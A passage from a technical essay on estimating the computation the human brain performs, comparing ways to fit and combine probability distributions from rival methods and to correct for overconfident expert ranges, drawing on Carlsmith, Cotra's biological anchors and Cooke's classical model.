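The single log-normal fits well in the middle. All of Carlsmith's credences are multiples of 5%, and he warns that they kept shifting as he met new evidence, so a miss of two percentage points doesn't matter. But the log-normal gives the top band only 0.9%, where he gives 5%. It can match the top band only by fitting worse elsewhere. Forcing it through the 45% and 95% points raises σ to 3.4 and puts 24% of the probability below 10¹³, where he puts 15%.

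The mean of the single log-normal is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times its median. Half of this mean comes from values above 10²⁸ FLOP/s, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 27 million. These values are far above 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the highest energy-based limit that Carlsmith discusses. He does not consider that limit certain, but his credences don't support any particular distribution above it.

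### Why the mixture's close fit proves little

The mixture has five adjustable numbers: two centres, two values of σ and one weight. Carlsmith's five credences must add up to 100%, so only four of them are free. We should therefore expect a close fit, and other mixtures fit even better. One with 90% centred at 15.0 (σ 2.1) and 10% centred at 21 (σ 2) comes within 0.4 percentage points of every band. Taken literally, the two mixtures lead to different conclusions. The first gives a 1 in 5 chance that the brain belongs to a demanding type that needs around 10^19.3 FLOP/s, while the second gives a 1 in 10 chance and a demanding type that needs around 10²¹.

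The bands barely constrain the σ of the second mixture's upper component. Reducing it from 2 to 1 changes no band by more than 0.3 points, but lowers the mixture's mean from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

A distribution with only three adjustable numbers and no separate hypotheses fits just as well. Below its median of 10^15.3, it is half a bell curve on the log scale with a σ of 2.2. Above the median, the chance of exceeding a value halves with every 1.7 orders of magnitude. The distribution matches every band to within half a point, and its mean is infinite because the value grows about 50-fold each time the probability halves.

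The variance split is no more secure, because it depends on how someone divides the possibilities into hypotheses. In the 80/20 mixture, the variance is 3.9 within the hypotheses and 3.4 between them, so 46% is between. But Carlsmith's five bands could also count as five hypotheses. If the outer bands end at 10¹¹ and 10²², and every order of magnitude within a band is equally likely, the total variance is still 7.3, but 93% of it is between bands.

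### What would justify a mixture

A mixture is useful if someone can name the hypotheses and work out a range for each one before looking at the overall credences. Hypotheses about how much detail a model needs inside each neuron are good candidates. The Izhikevich model, a fairly simple description of a spiking neuron, takes about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron when it updates every millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed biophysical simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed a very large network to get a good fit. Running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

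The figure of 10²¹ matters only if the brain's performance depends on everything that such a network captures, in which case simple models use a million times too little computation. Carlsmith finds the result interesting but gives it little weight on its own, partly because the network had to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might be adequate.

Carlsmith thinks the right budget for firing decisions could plausibly lie between that of the Izhikevich model and the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s of the Hodgkin-Huxley model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question. The candidates include glial cells, hormones, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the diffusion of signalling molecules, and a model might need any combination of them. Ten such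 yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 hypotheses, and a mixture of so many could be as smooth as a single distribution.

A two-part mixture is therefore most useful when one question matters much more than the others. As a rough test, learning the answer should change a person's estimate by more than their remaining uncertainty. Two equally likely log-normals with the same σ form separate humps only if their centres are more than 2σ apart. The two-formula example passes easily, with centres about 5σ apart. The 80/20 mixture has a single peak and a long slope to the right, so its shape is no evidence of two kinds of answer.

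The two-formula example has a clear rationale, but its tails are far too thin to match Carlsmith's credences. It puts only 0.3% of its probability below 10¹³ FLOP/s and about 1 in 30,000 above 10²¹. His reasons for the low band include an average firing rate below 0.1 per second and the possibility that one FLOP could cover several spikes. For the high band, he allows that the experts and arguments pointing to lower numbers might be misguided, or that the brain uses physical processes that are easy for cells but take a lot of arithmetic to imitate.

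Some of the probability isn't based on a specific hypothesis. One of his reasons for putting 20% on the band from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ is that it covers four orders of magnitude. He attributes part of the top 5% to uncertainty about what the question means, and adds that "long tails seem appropriate in contexts with this level of uncertainty". Dividing this probability between two named hypotheses would make general caution look like a finding about neurons.

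### How little of the doubt comes from the factors

Multiplying the three factors gives a variance of 0.74², or 0.55. The single log-normal fitted to Carlsmith's credences has a variance of 5.5, and the 80/20 mixture has 7.3. Uncertainty about the factors is therefore only about 10% of the total variance under the single log-normal and 8% under the mixture.

This comparison is rough because it assumes his factor ranges are 90% intervals. If they were 68% intervals, the product would have a σ of 1.22 and would still account for only 27% of the variance in the single fit.

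A tenth may also overstate measurement's share of the uncertainty, because most of the factor variance comes from FLOPs per spike, which is partly a question about models. The synapse count and the firing rate together account for only about 3% of the variance in the single fit. Learning both exactly would reduce σ from 2.34 to 2.30.

The rest is partly doubt about which model is right, but detailed models also have uncertain factors of their own, and Carlsmith widened his range out of general caution. Still, most of the specific reasons he gives for values above 10¹⁷ concern what a model has to include: finer time-steps, more variables at each synapse, or more computation in the dendrites and in learning. Better counts of synapses and spikes would not settle which of these a model needs.

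The largest source of uncertainty is which details a faithful model of the brain needs. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy to find out. Researchers would collect data on structure, molecules and activity from the same individual animals, in species with small nervous systems such as roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. The answer might not carry over to humans unchanged.

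### Which distribution to use

The main advantage of a single log-normal is that two numbers describe it, a median of 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a factor of about 220 in either direction. Other people can check the fit by hand and combine it with further log-normal factors using the sum of squares. It also doesn't require specifying the separate hypotheses. Anyone who uses it should add that Carlsmith puts about six times as much probability above 10²¹ FLOP/s as the log-normal does.

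A histogram that uses the five credences unchanged is the most faithful choice. It needs extra assumptions only for questions that depend on how probability is spread within a band or where the outer bands end. The mean, for example, can depend heavily on those outer limits. If each order of magnitude within a band is equally likely, the mean is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s when the top band ends at 10²² FLOP/s, and 250 times higher when it ends at 10²⁵.

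A lopsided distribution is a reasonable compromise for someone who needs a smooth curve but has no particular hypotheses in mind. Its upper tail has to be heavy as well as longer than the lower one. A split log-normal with a median of 10^15.3 and a σ of 2.2 below and 2.9 above still puts only 2.5% of its probability above 10²¹, and it puts 25% between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹, where the credence is 20%. The half-bell distribution with a power-law tail avoids both problems, but anyone who wants its mean has to choose where to cut off the tail.

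The table shows when the choice affects an answer. The column for three factors uses the log-normal with a σ of 0.74.

| | Three factors alone | One log-normal | 80/20 mixture | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is enough | 91% | 60% | 62% | 63% |
| Chance that the brain needs more than 10¹⁹ | Practically zero | 6% | 12% | 11% |
| Chance that it needs more than 10²¹ | Practically zero | 0.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
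| Mean, FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Infinite |

For someone with a 10¹⁶ FLOP/s machine, the three distributions fitted to the credences are interchangeable. But treating the three-factor estimate as if it covered all the uncertainty would be a serious mistake, because it lowers the estimated chance that the machine falls short from about 40% to 9%.

The choice matters even less to someone who needs only a central figure, such as the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s used in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. The medians of the fitted distributions are all within a factor of three of that figure.

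In forecasts of dates, the choice affects the late end much more than the average. If computing power per dollar doubles at a steady rate, replacing the single log-normal with the 80/20 mixture lengthens the average wait by less than one doubling time. But it raises the 95th percentile from 10^19.3 to 10^20.9 FLOP/s, which adds about five doubling times to the late end of the forecast. A planner who needs to know how late the date could reasonably be should use the mixture, the histogram or the power-law tail.

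The lower tail matters when brain compute is the divisor, as in estimates of how many brain-like systems a data centre could run. Under the single log-normal, the average number of systems is two million times the median, and half of that average comes from the possibility that a brain needs less than about 700 FLOP/s, which is fewer than one operation per second for every hundred million neurons. Using an average here therefore requires first setting a minimum for brain compute, whichever distribution is chosen.

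## Should the distributions from rival methods be averaged or multiplied?

The mixtures fitted to Carlsmith's credences are averages of the hypotheses' distributions, weighted by credence. Other ways to combine distributions can give very different answers.

Suppose one method estimates that a task needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and another estimates 10²¹ FLOP/s. On a log₁₀ scale, their distributions are bell curves centred at 15 and 21, with σ of 1 and 2 respectively. Let f₁ and f₂ be the densities of these curves, and let w₁ and w₂ be weights that sum to 1.

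### Four rules

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the densities at each value x:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes a weighted geometric average. The constant c makes the total probability equal to 1:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^(w₁) × f₂(x)^(w₂)

Multiplying densities leaves out the weights:

f(x) = c × f₁(x) × f₂(x)

Averaging quantiles works with percentiles instead of densities. If Q₁(p) is the value that the first distribution has a probability p of falling below, then

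Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p)

The combined median is the average of the two medians, the combined 95th percentile is the average of the two 95th percentiles, and so on. With equal weights, the four rules give these results:

| Rule | Mean of the logarithm | σ | 90% interval, FLOP/s | Chance of exceeding 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 18 | 3.4 | 5 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10²³ | 42% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 16.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3% |
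| Multiplying densities | 16.2 | 0.9 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.09% |
| Averaging quantiles | 18 | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10²⁰ | 25% |

The linear pool has two humps, and its density at 10¹⁸ is about a sixth of its density at 10¹⁵. The quantile average has a single peak at 10¹⁸, close to the bottom of the dip between those humps. Logarithmic pooling can't produce two humps from two bell curves. Bell curves are log-concave, a property that guarantees a single peak, and *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) proves that logarithmic pooling is the only rule that always gives a log-concave result when every input is log-concave.

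Logarithmic pooling and multiplication both rule out any value to which even one input distribution gives zero probability, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. For example, if Carlsmith's factor ranges are hard limits, combining the three-factor estimate with other methods in either way would exclude values above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, however strongly the other methods supported them.

The choice of scale also affects two of the rules. Averaging the medians on the ordinary FLOP/s scale gives 5 × 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁸. Multiplying the densities on that scale lowers the combined median from 10^16.2 to 10^14.4, which is below both original medians. This happens because multiplying assumes that both methods started from a prior that is flat on the chosen scale. A prior that is flat in FLOP/s makes the range from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ a million times more likely than the range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. If both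 distributions already include this preference for high values, the combination should count it only once, and removing the extra copy lowers the answer. Linear and logarithmic pooling give the same answer on either scale.

### Inverse-variance weighting

Multiplying two bell curves adds their exponents, which gives

−(x − m₁)²/(2σ₁²) − (x − m₂)²/(2σ₂²)

This is still a quadratic in x, so the result is another bell curve. Collecting the terms gives

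1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

m = (m₁/σ₁² + m₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The precision is 1/σ². In the example the precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the centre is (15 × 1 + 21 × 0.25)/1.25 = 16.2, and σ is √(1/1.25) = 0.89. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights averages the precisions instead of adding them, which leaves the centre at 16.2 but increases σ to 1.26.

A reply to Grilo (2022), in *When should the inverse-variance method be applied to distributions?*, points out that the formula is exact only for bell curves. Log-normal estimates therefore need to be converted to logarithms first. Using the means and variances of the unconverted values would give the second estimate practically no influence.

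Medical researchers use the same formula to combine studies. *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis* (Rice, Higgins and Lumley, 2018) explains that if all the studies estimate one true value without bias, no unbiased estimate has a smaller variance than the one the formula gives.

The formula for the combined σ doesn't contain the centres, so two methods that agreed perfectly would produce the same σ of 0.89 as two methods that differ by a factor of a million. But if both methods measured the same thing and their σs were right, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. A gap of at least 6, or 2.7 standard deviations, would then happen about once in 140 cases. More likely, one of the σs is too small or the methods measure different things.

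Medical researchers often handle such conflicts with a random-effects model, which allows the true value to vary between studies and adds the variance of those differences to each study's own. In Rice and colleagues' example of six studies of a genetic variant's effect on blood pressure, allowing for differences between the studies barely changed the estimated effect, from −0.45 to −0.44, but more than doubled its variance. In the FLOP/s example, the standard method adds a variance of 15.5 to each estimate. The centre moves to 17.75 and σ rises to 3.0, which makes the distribution nearly as wide as the linear pool. Two estimates are too few to measure the extra variance well, but a σ of 3.0 is more believable than 0.89.

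### Roodman's argument against averaging

Cotra's forecast averages several anchors, each of which uses a biological quantity to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The researcher David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to the averaging. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his summary and readers' replies.

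His argument runs as follows:

1. Every framework in the forecast measures the same quantity.
2. Bayesian reasoning combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their distributions.
3. Averaging the distributions therefore discards useful information, namely that the frameworks have to agree.

The argument also needs the measurements to be independent, which the summary doesn't mention.

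Roodman acknowledged that multiplying can put the answer in the "no-man's-land" between two distributions that hardly overlap, as it does in the example. He considered that answer the "least unlikely estimate given what we know". But he wanted Cotra to ask how such different frameworks could be reconciled, rather than simply multiply her distributions. He came to favour a single framework with two levels of training. The lower level trains one neural network, which corresponds to an animal learning as it matures. The upper level searches for a good design, which corresponds to AI research or to evolution. Each step of the upper level requires a complete run of the lower one.

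The replies on the forum rejected the idea that the frameworks are measurements. One commenter described Cotra's approach as assigning probabilities to different possibilities for what the first achievable transformative AI will look like. Some anchors assume that training can use short tasks and others assume that it needs long ones, so they can't both describe that system. On this view, multiplying is meaningless because there is no reason to expect the frameworks to agree.

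### Do the anchors measure one thing?

Roodman's first premise is true in the sense that all the anchors are about one quantity, the computation needed for training, but this isn't enough to justify multiplying. Suppose someone has left the butter either in the kitchen, at 20°C, or in the freezer, at −18°C. The butter has one temperature, but multiplying the distributions from equally accurate thermometers in the two places would give an answer of 1°C, which the butter can't be in either place.

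Bayes' rule allows multiplication when the truth affects both readings. If x is the truth,

P(x | both readings) ∝ P(x) × P(reading 1 | x) × P(reading 2 | x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the readings are independent once x is fixed. For two hypotheses of which exactly one is true, the correct formula is

P(x) = P(H₁) × P(x | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(x | H₂)

This is linear pooling, with credences as the weights. The distribution for a short-task anchor describes the amount of computation that training would need if short tasks were enough, so it belongs in the second formula. The forum replies are right about these anchors.

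The anchors' errors are not independent either, because several anchors start from the same estimate of brain compute, and an error in that estimate would affect all of those anchors. Ten independent measurements that each have a σ of 1 have a combined σ of 0.32. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the combined σ is 0.74, and adding more measurements could never bring it below about 0.71.

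### Are the anchors really rival hypotheses?

The case for averaging also has a weak point, because not every anchor is a hypothesis about how the first system will be trained. One commenter noted that Cotra could have adjusted the evolution anchor for how much more efficient human engineers might be than natural selection. She instead treated it as a soft upper bound. If evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers should need no more than that, and they may need far less. Averaging this bound with the estimates treats it as if the true value were likely to be near it.

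The correct way to use an uncertain bound B is to multiply the density of the estimate by the chance that the bound is above each value:

f(x) = c × f₁(x) × P(B ≥ x)

If the distribution centred at 21 is an upper bound, the combined estimate stays at 15.0 with a σ of 1.0, because the estimate was already very likely to be below the bound. Linear pooling would have moved the mean to 18.

Another commenter pointed out that the hypotheses might not be exclusive. If several kinds of training would work, the first to become affordable determines the date, so the forecast should use the smallest requirement. The forecast should use the largest requirement if a system has to meet several at once.

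Roodman's call for a single framework is still useful. In his version, total computation is roughly the computation per training run times the number of runs. Learning in one lifetime counts as a single run, and evolution as an enormous number. The disagreement between these anchors then becomes uncertainty about a factor, which researchers can study directly. His framework could also be wrong, so a forecaster who adopted it should keep some credence in others.

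Evidence can also change the weights of rival hypotheses. Suppose the distributions centred at 15 and 21 belong to two hypotheses with 50% credence each, and a new independent measurement gives 16 with a σ of 1. This result is 15 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so credence in the first rises to 94%. We can therefore average the distributions and still learn which hypothesis is best, as long as we update the weights.

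### Shared and private evidence

Much of the theory of pooling concerns opinions held by different people. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the right rule depends on whether those people have the same evidence.

If they do, it is sensible to require that the result be the same whether they learn something new before or after they pool. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) call rules that meet this requirement "externally Bayesian" in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Logarithmic pooling meets it. If two experts hold the distributions in the example and both then learn of the measurement at 16, the pooled centre is 16.1 whether they update or pool first. With linear pooling at fixed equal weights, the centre is 16.3 if they update first and 15.6 if they pool first.

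Updating multiplies each density by the same function L(x), which represents the new evidence. In the logarithmic pool this contributes L^(w₁) × L^(w₂), which equals L because the weights total 1, so pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling afterwards. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only one with this property. Dietrich and List add that weaker conditions also allow versions whose weights depend on the opinions being pooled. *Combining Probability Distributions*, a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek, covers rules for forming a consensus or using experts' opinions.

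Linear pooling has a different justification. If there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only rule that leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged and makes the group's probability for any event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List consider this a good reason to use linear pooling as a fair compromise, but not as a way of finding the truth.

Both linear and logarithmic pooling give the wrong answer when people have separate evidence. Suppose two experts each think an event is 90% likely, after starting from a shared prior of 50%. Each expert's evidence favours the event by 9 to 1. If the evidence is independent, together it favours the event by 81 to 1, so the group should be 98.8% confident. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 90%.

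Multiplying gives the correct answer here because the prior is flat. Otherwise it counts the shared prior once for each expert. Dietrich and List correct this by dividing out the extra copies. For two experts with a shared prior p,

f(x) = c × f₁(x) × f₂(x) / p(x)

For n experts, the formula divides the product of their distributions by their shared prior, p(x), raised to the power n − 1. Suppose two experts each give a probability of 90%. If their prior was already 90%, neither has learned anything on balance, and the formula correctly leaves the group at 90%. If their prior was 10%, both have found strong evidence, and the formula gives 99.9%.

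The most common situation is probably in between, since experts on the brain have read many of the same papers but have also done their own research. Dietrich and List note that partly shared evidence requires more complicated rules. If the experts use the same model, *Combining Evidence* (2022) recommends merging their data and analysing them together rather than pooling their conclusions.

### Why averages of good forecasts are too wide

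A forecaster is calibrated if the truth falls below their 5th percentile 5% of the time, below their median half the time, and so on. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) found that a weighted average of different calibrated probabilities for an event is never calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extended this to full distributions and showed that the average is too spread out.

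Their proof uses the percentile where the truth falls in each forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, this percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In a linear pool, the truth's percentile is the weighted average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. Averages tend to be less extreme than the numbers averaged, so the truth lands near the middle of the pool too often.

Suppose two forecasters want to know how many spikes arrive at the brain's synapses per second. One knows the exact synapse count and the other knows the exact average firing rate, and each has a calibrated distribution for the factor they don't know. If the two factors are independent, a 90% interval from the equal-weight average (linear pool) of their distributions for the total contains the truth 99% of the time.

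No pooling rule in the table fully solves this problem. If the true value of each factor is twice its expected median, but each forecaster knows about only one of the doublings, each gives a median twice the original. All four rules then give a combined median of twice the original, although the true number is four times the original. The forecasters would get the exact answer by telling each other what they know.

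Linear pooling often works well in practice because many forecasts are too narrow, and pooling adds width that compensates for this. When the forecasts are not too narrow, one way to remove the extra width is to shrink each distribution around its median before averaging, using a factor fitted to past forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan cite weather forecasts with fitted factors from 0.65 to 1.03. No such factor can be fitted for brain compute, because nobody has a record of resolved forecasts of it.

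These results don't count against averaging forecasts based on mutually exclusive hypotheses. The theorem assumes that every input is calibrated unconditionally, but a forecast based on one hypothesis is meant to be calibrated only if that hypothesis is true.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as linear pooling but a smaller variance. Averaging quantiles also performed better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For a panel of experts, *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes using the median of their cumulative probabilities at each value, which under certain conditions is equivalent to aggregating quantiles.

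The narrower result from averaging quantiles can be overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested this method on 49 studies in which experts had given quantiles. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies, compared with two for an equal-weight average of the distributions. Quantile averaging therefore seems risky for brain compute, where the experts' σs are in doubt.

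### Choosing a rule

Whether to average or multiply the distributions depends on how they are related. The next table applies this to the same two curves, centred at 15 and 21.

| What the two distributions represent | What to do | Centre | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements of one quantity | Multiply | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| Two equally credible hypotheses, only one of which is true | Average the densities | 18 | 3.4 |
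| Two experts' interpretations of the same evidence | Pool logarithmically | 16.2 | 1.3 |
| An estimate and an upper bound on it | Use the bound as a constraint | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Two methods that would both work | Take the smaller requirement | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Two requirements that a system must meet | Take the larger requirement | 21.0 | 2.0 |

Many problems need more than one of these rules. A forecaster can multiply the distributions from independent measurements that bear on each hypothesis, then average across the hypotheses, weighting each by its updated credence.

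Distributions from rival methods should be multiplied only if the methods measure the same quantity. Similarly, Gelman and O'Rourke (2024) argue in *Statistics as a social activity* that the standard way to combine data from separate studies, adding log-likelihoods (which is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods), is correct only if nobody questions the model that connects the data to the answer.

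A forecaster can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose each method in the example has a 10% chance of being irrelevant, in which case its result could fall anywhere between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Suppose also that the forecaster's prior for the true value is flat over the same range. Before the forecaster sees the results, there is an 81% chance that both methods are relevant. After the methods give 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP/s, that chance falls to 24%, and the combined distribution is mostly a mixture with peaks near the two original estimates. If the second result had been 10¹⁷ instead, the chance would have risen to 88%, and multiplying the distributions would have been a good approximation.

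### The four methods for estimating brain compute

Carlsmith's report uses four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts, and includes the three-factor estimate. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do, such as some of the visual system, and scales that system's computation up to the whole brain. The limit method uses energy and physics to find a maximum. The communication method uses the amount of information the brain's parts send one another.

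Within the mechanistic method, the formula that counts spikes and the one that updates every synapse each millisecond are rivals, so their distributions should be averaged. The functional method relies mostly on different evidence, so its distribution can be multiplied by that average, as long as both methods estimate the same version of brain compute.

Even a rough estimate can help choose between formulas whose medians differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the credences are 75% for the spike formula (median 10^15 FLOP/s) and 25% for the time-step formula (median 10^18.5 FLOP/s), as before. A functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s with a σ of 2 would cut the credence in the time-step formula to 8%.

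This calculation makes sense if "brain compute" means enough FLOP/s to match the brain's performance. It is much weaker as an estimate of what a neuron-by-neuron model would need, because an artificial vision system may do the same job with a design that needs less compute.

The limit method gives an upper bound, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Giving that figure a quarter of the weight in a linear pool with the log-normal fitted to Carlsmith's credences would raise the average base-10 logarithm by 1.6, equivalent to a factor of about 40. Cutting off the same log-normal at the limit hardly changes its median but lowers its mean from 5 × 10²¹ to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Since Carlsmith isn't certain of the limit, a gradual cut-off would represent his view better.

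The communication method is harder to use because it requires deciding how much computation goes with a given amount of communication. Suppose uncertainty about that relationship gives its estimate a σ of 3, with the same median as the three-factor estimate. Multiplying the two distributions would barely change the three-factor estimate, narrowing its σ from 0.74 to 0.72. Averaging them with equal weights would widen σ to 2.2, even though the communication estimate provides no reason to doubt the other one.

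Carlsmith's overall credences already take all four methods into account, so multiplying them by the result of any one method would count that method's evidence twice.

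## How far can experts' ranges be trusted, and how should experts be weighted?

Pooling rules treat the width of each expert's distribution as accurate, but people usually state ranges that are too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv reported in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time, and experts are about as overconfident as novices. Hammitt and Shlyakhter reported in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999) that 20–45% of true values typically fall outside even people's 98% ranges, when only 2% should.

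Strong incentives to be accurate don't seem to prevent overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results.

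### Errors in physics, population and energy

The error bars on physical measurements have also been too narrow. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) compared early measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones. If the early error bars had been right, about 2% of the new results would have been more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. The actual share was 10% to 40%, depending on the quantity.

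Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that large errors were far more common than a bell curve predicts in three kinds of data: physical measurements, the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985, and US energy forecasts for 1990. Experience did not always make the stated error bars more reliable. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but their error bars also shrank, so the errors stayed just as large in proportion.

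The forecasters gave low and high values without a probability, so the energy results depend on Shlyakhter's assumption that each range was a 68% interval. He also left out about a quarter of the forecasts, whose errors were more than 100 times the stated standard deviation, so the full record was even worse than the part he analyzed.

To describe these errors, he assumed that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, where

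t = 1 + u|Z|

and Z follows a standard bell curve. A larger u means more overconfidence. The physical measurements fitted a u of about 1, and the population and energy projections a u of about 3. Because t varies, the errors have heavier tails than any single bell curve.

### What wider ranges do to a product

If someone widens every factor's interval by the same multiple k on the log scale, the σ of the product also grows by k:

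√(k²σ₁² + k²σ₂² + k²σ₃²) = k√(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

Suppose Carlsmith's three ranges are 90% intervals that, as is typical, contain the truth only half the time. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre and 90% lies within 1.645, so k = 1.645/0.674 = 2.44. The table compares this correction with Shlyakhter's model, applied to the logarithms of the three factors.

| Assumption | How often a stated 90% interval contains the truth | Multiple for each σ | σ for brain compute |
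|---|---|---|---|
| The ranges are accurate | 90% | 1 | 0.74 |
| Shlyakhter's model, u = 1 | 67% | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Bell curve, half the intervals miss | 50% | 2.44 | 1.82 |
| Shlyakhter's model, u = 3 | 45% | 3.85 | 2.86 |

With a σ of 1.82, the 90% interval for brain compute runs from 10¹² to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The chance of exceeding 10¹⁷ rises from 1 in 280 to about 1 in 7, and the mean rises from 4 times the median to about 6,000 times. Most of the extra width comes from the range for FLOPs per spike, and widening that range alone would raise σ to 1.54.

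Because σ is uncertain in Shlyakhter's model, the mean can again be infinite. With u = 1, the mean is infinite if the stated σ is above 0.43 orders of magnitude. FLOPs per spike has a σ of 0.61, so its mean would be infinite.

These corrections are rough because nobody knows how overconfident Carlsmith's ranges are. Some of the large errors in Shlyakhter's data came from systematic mistakes or a wrong model, so the correction already includes some uncertainty about which model is right. Someone who widens the factors and then adds rival formulas should use a smaller multiple to avoid counting that uncertainty twice.

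In *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, one contributor calls overconfidence a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, but says that changing how people are questioned might help a lot. Widening every expert's range by the same multiple would be wrong for many experts. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 intervals, stated at 90% confidence, from professional studies and found that overconfidence differed significantly between experts within the same study.

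### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model uses such differences to give experts unequal weights. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure:

1. The analyst writes seed questions. These come from the experts' field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts do not know.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and for the questions of real interest.
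3. The analyst uses the seed questions to calculate a calibration score for each expert.
4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero to anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off, and rescales the results to total one. These are the weights for a linear pool.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let s₁ to s₄ be the actual shares for M seed questions. The mismatch is

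D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts usually approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score compares an expert's distribution with a flat one. The flat distribution covers all the experts' ranges for that question, plus a margin that is usually 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this background range that the expert's four bins take up, the score is

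I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The analyst averages I over the questions. Hanea and Nane recommend making the background flat on a log scale if the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude. Such a background would suit brain compute.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a background range of ten orders of magnitude, and centre all their intervals in that range. Expert A gives narrow intervals and misses five answers, while Expert B gives intervals twice as wide and misses two.

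| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of 90% intervals, in orders of magnitude | 2 | 4 |
| Answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.014 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Weight | 3% | 97% |

Expert A's information score is twice Expert B's, but B's calibration score is about 60 times A's, so B gets nearly all the weight. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, A would get none. The information score matters mainly between experts with similar calibration, where it stops an expert from earning a high weight with uselessly wide ranges.

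Most real experts score poorly. Rongen, Nane and colleagues found that only 27% of 530 experts in 49 studies scored above 0.05 (*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, 2025).

### Does weighting by performance work?

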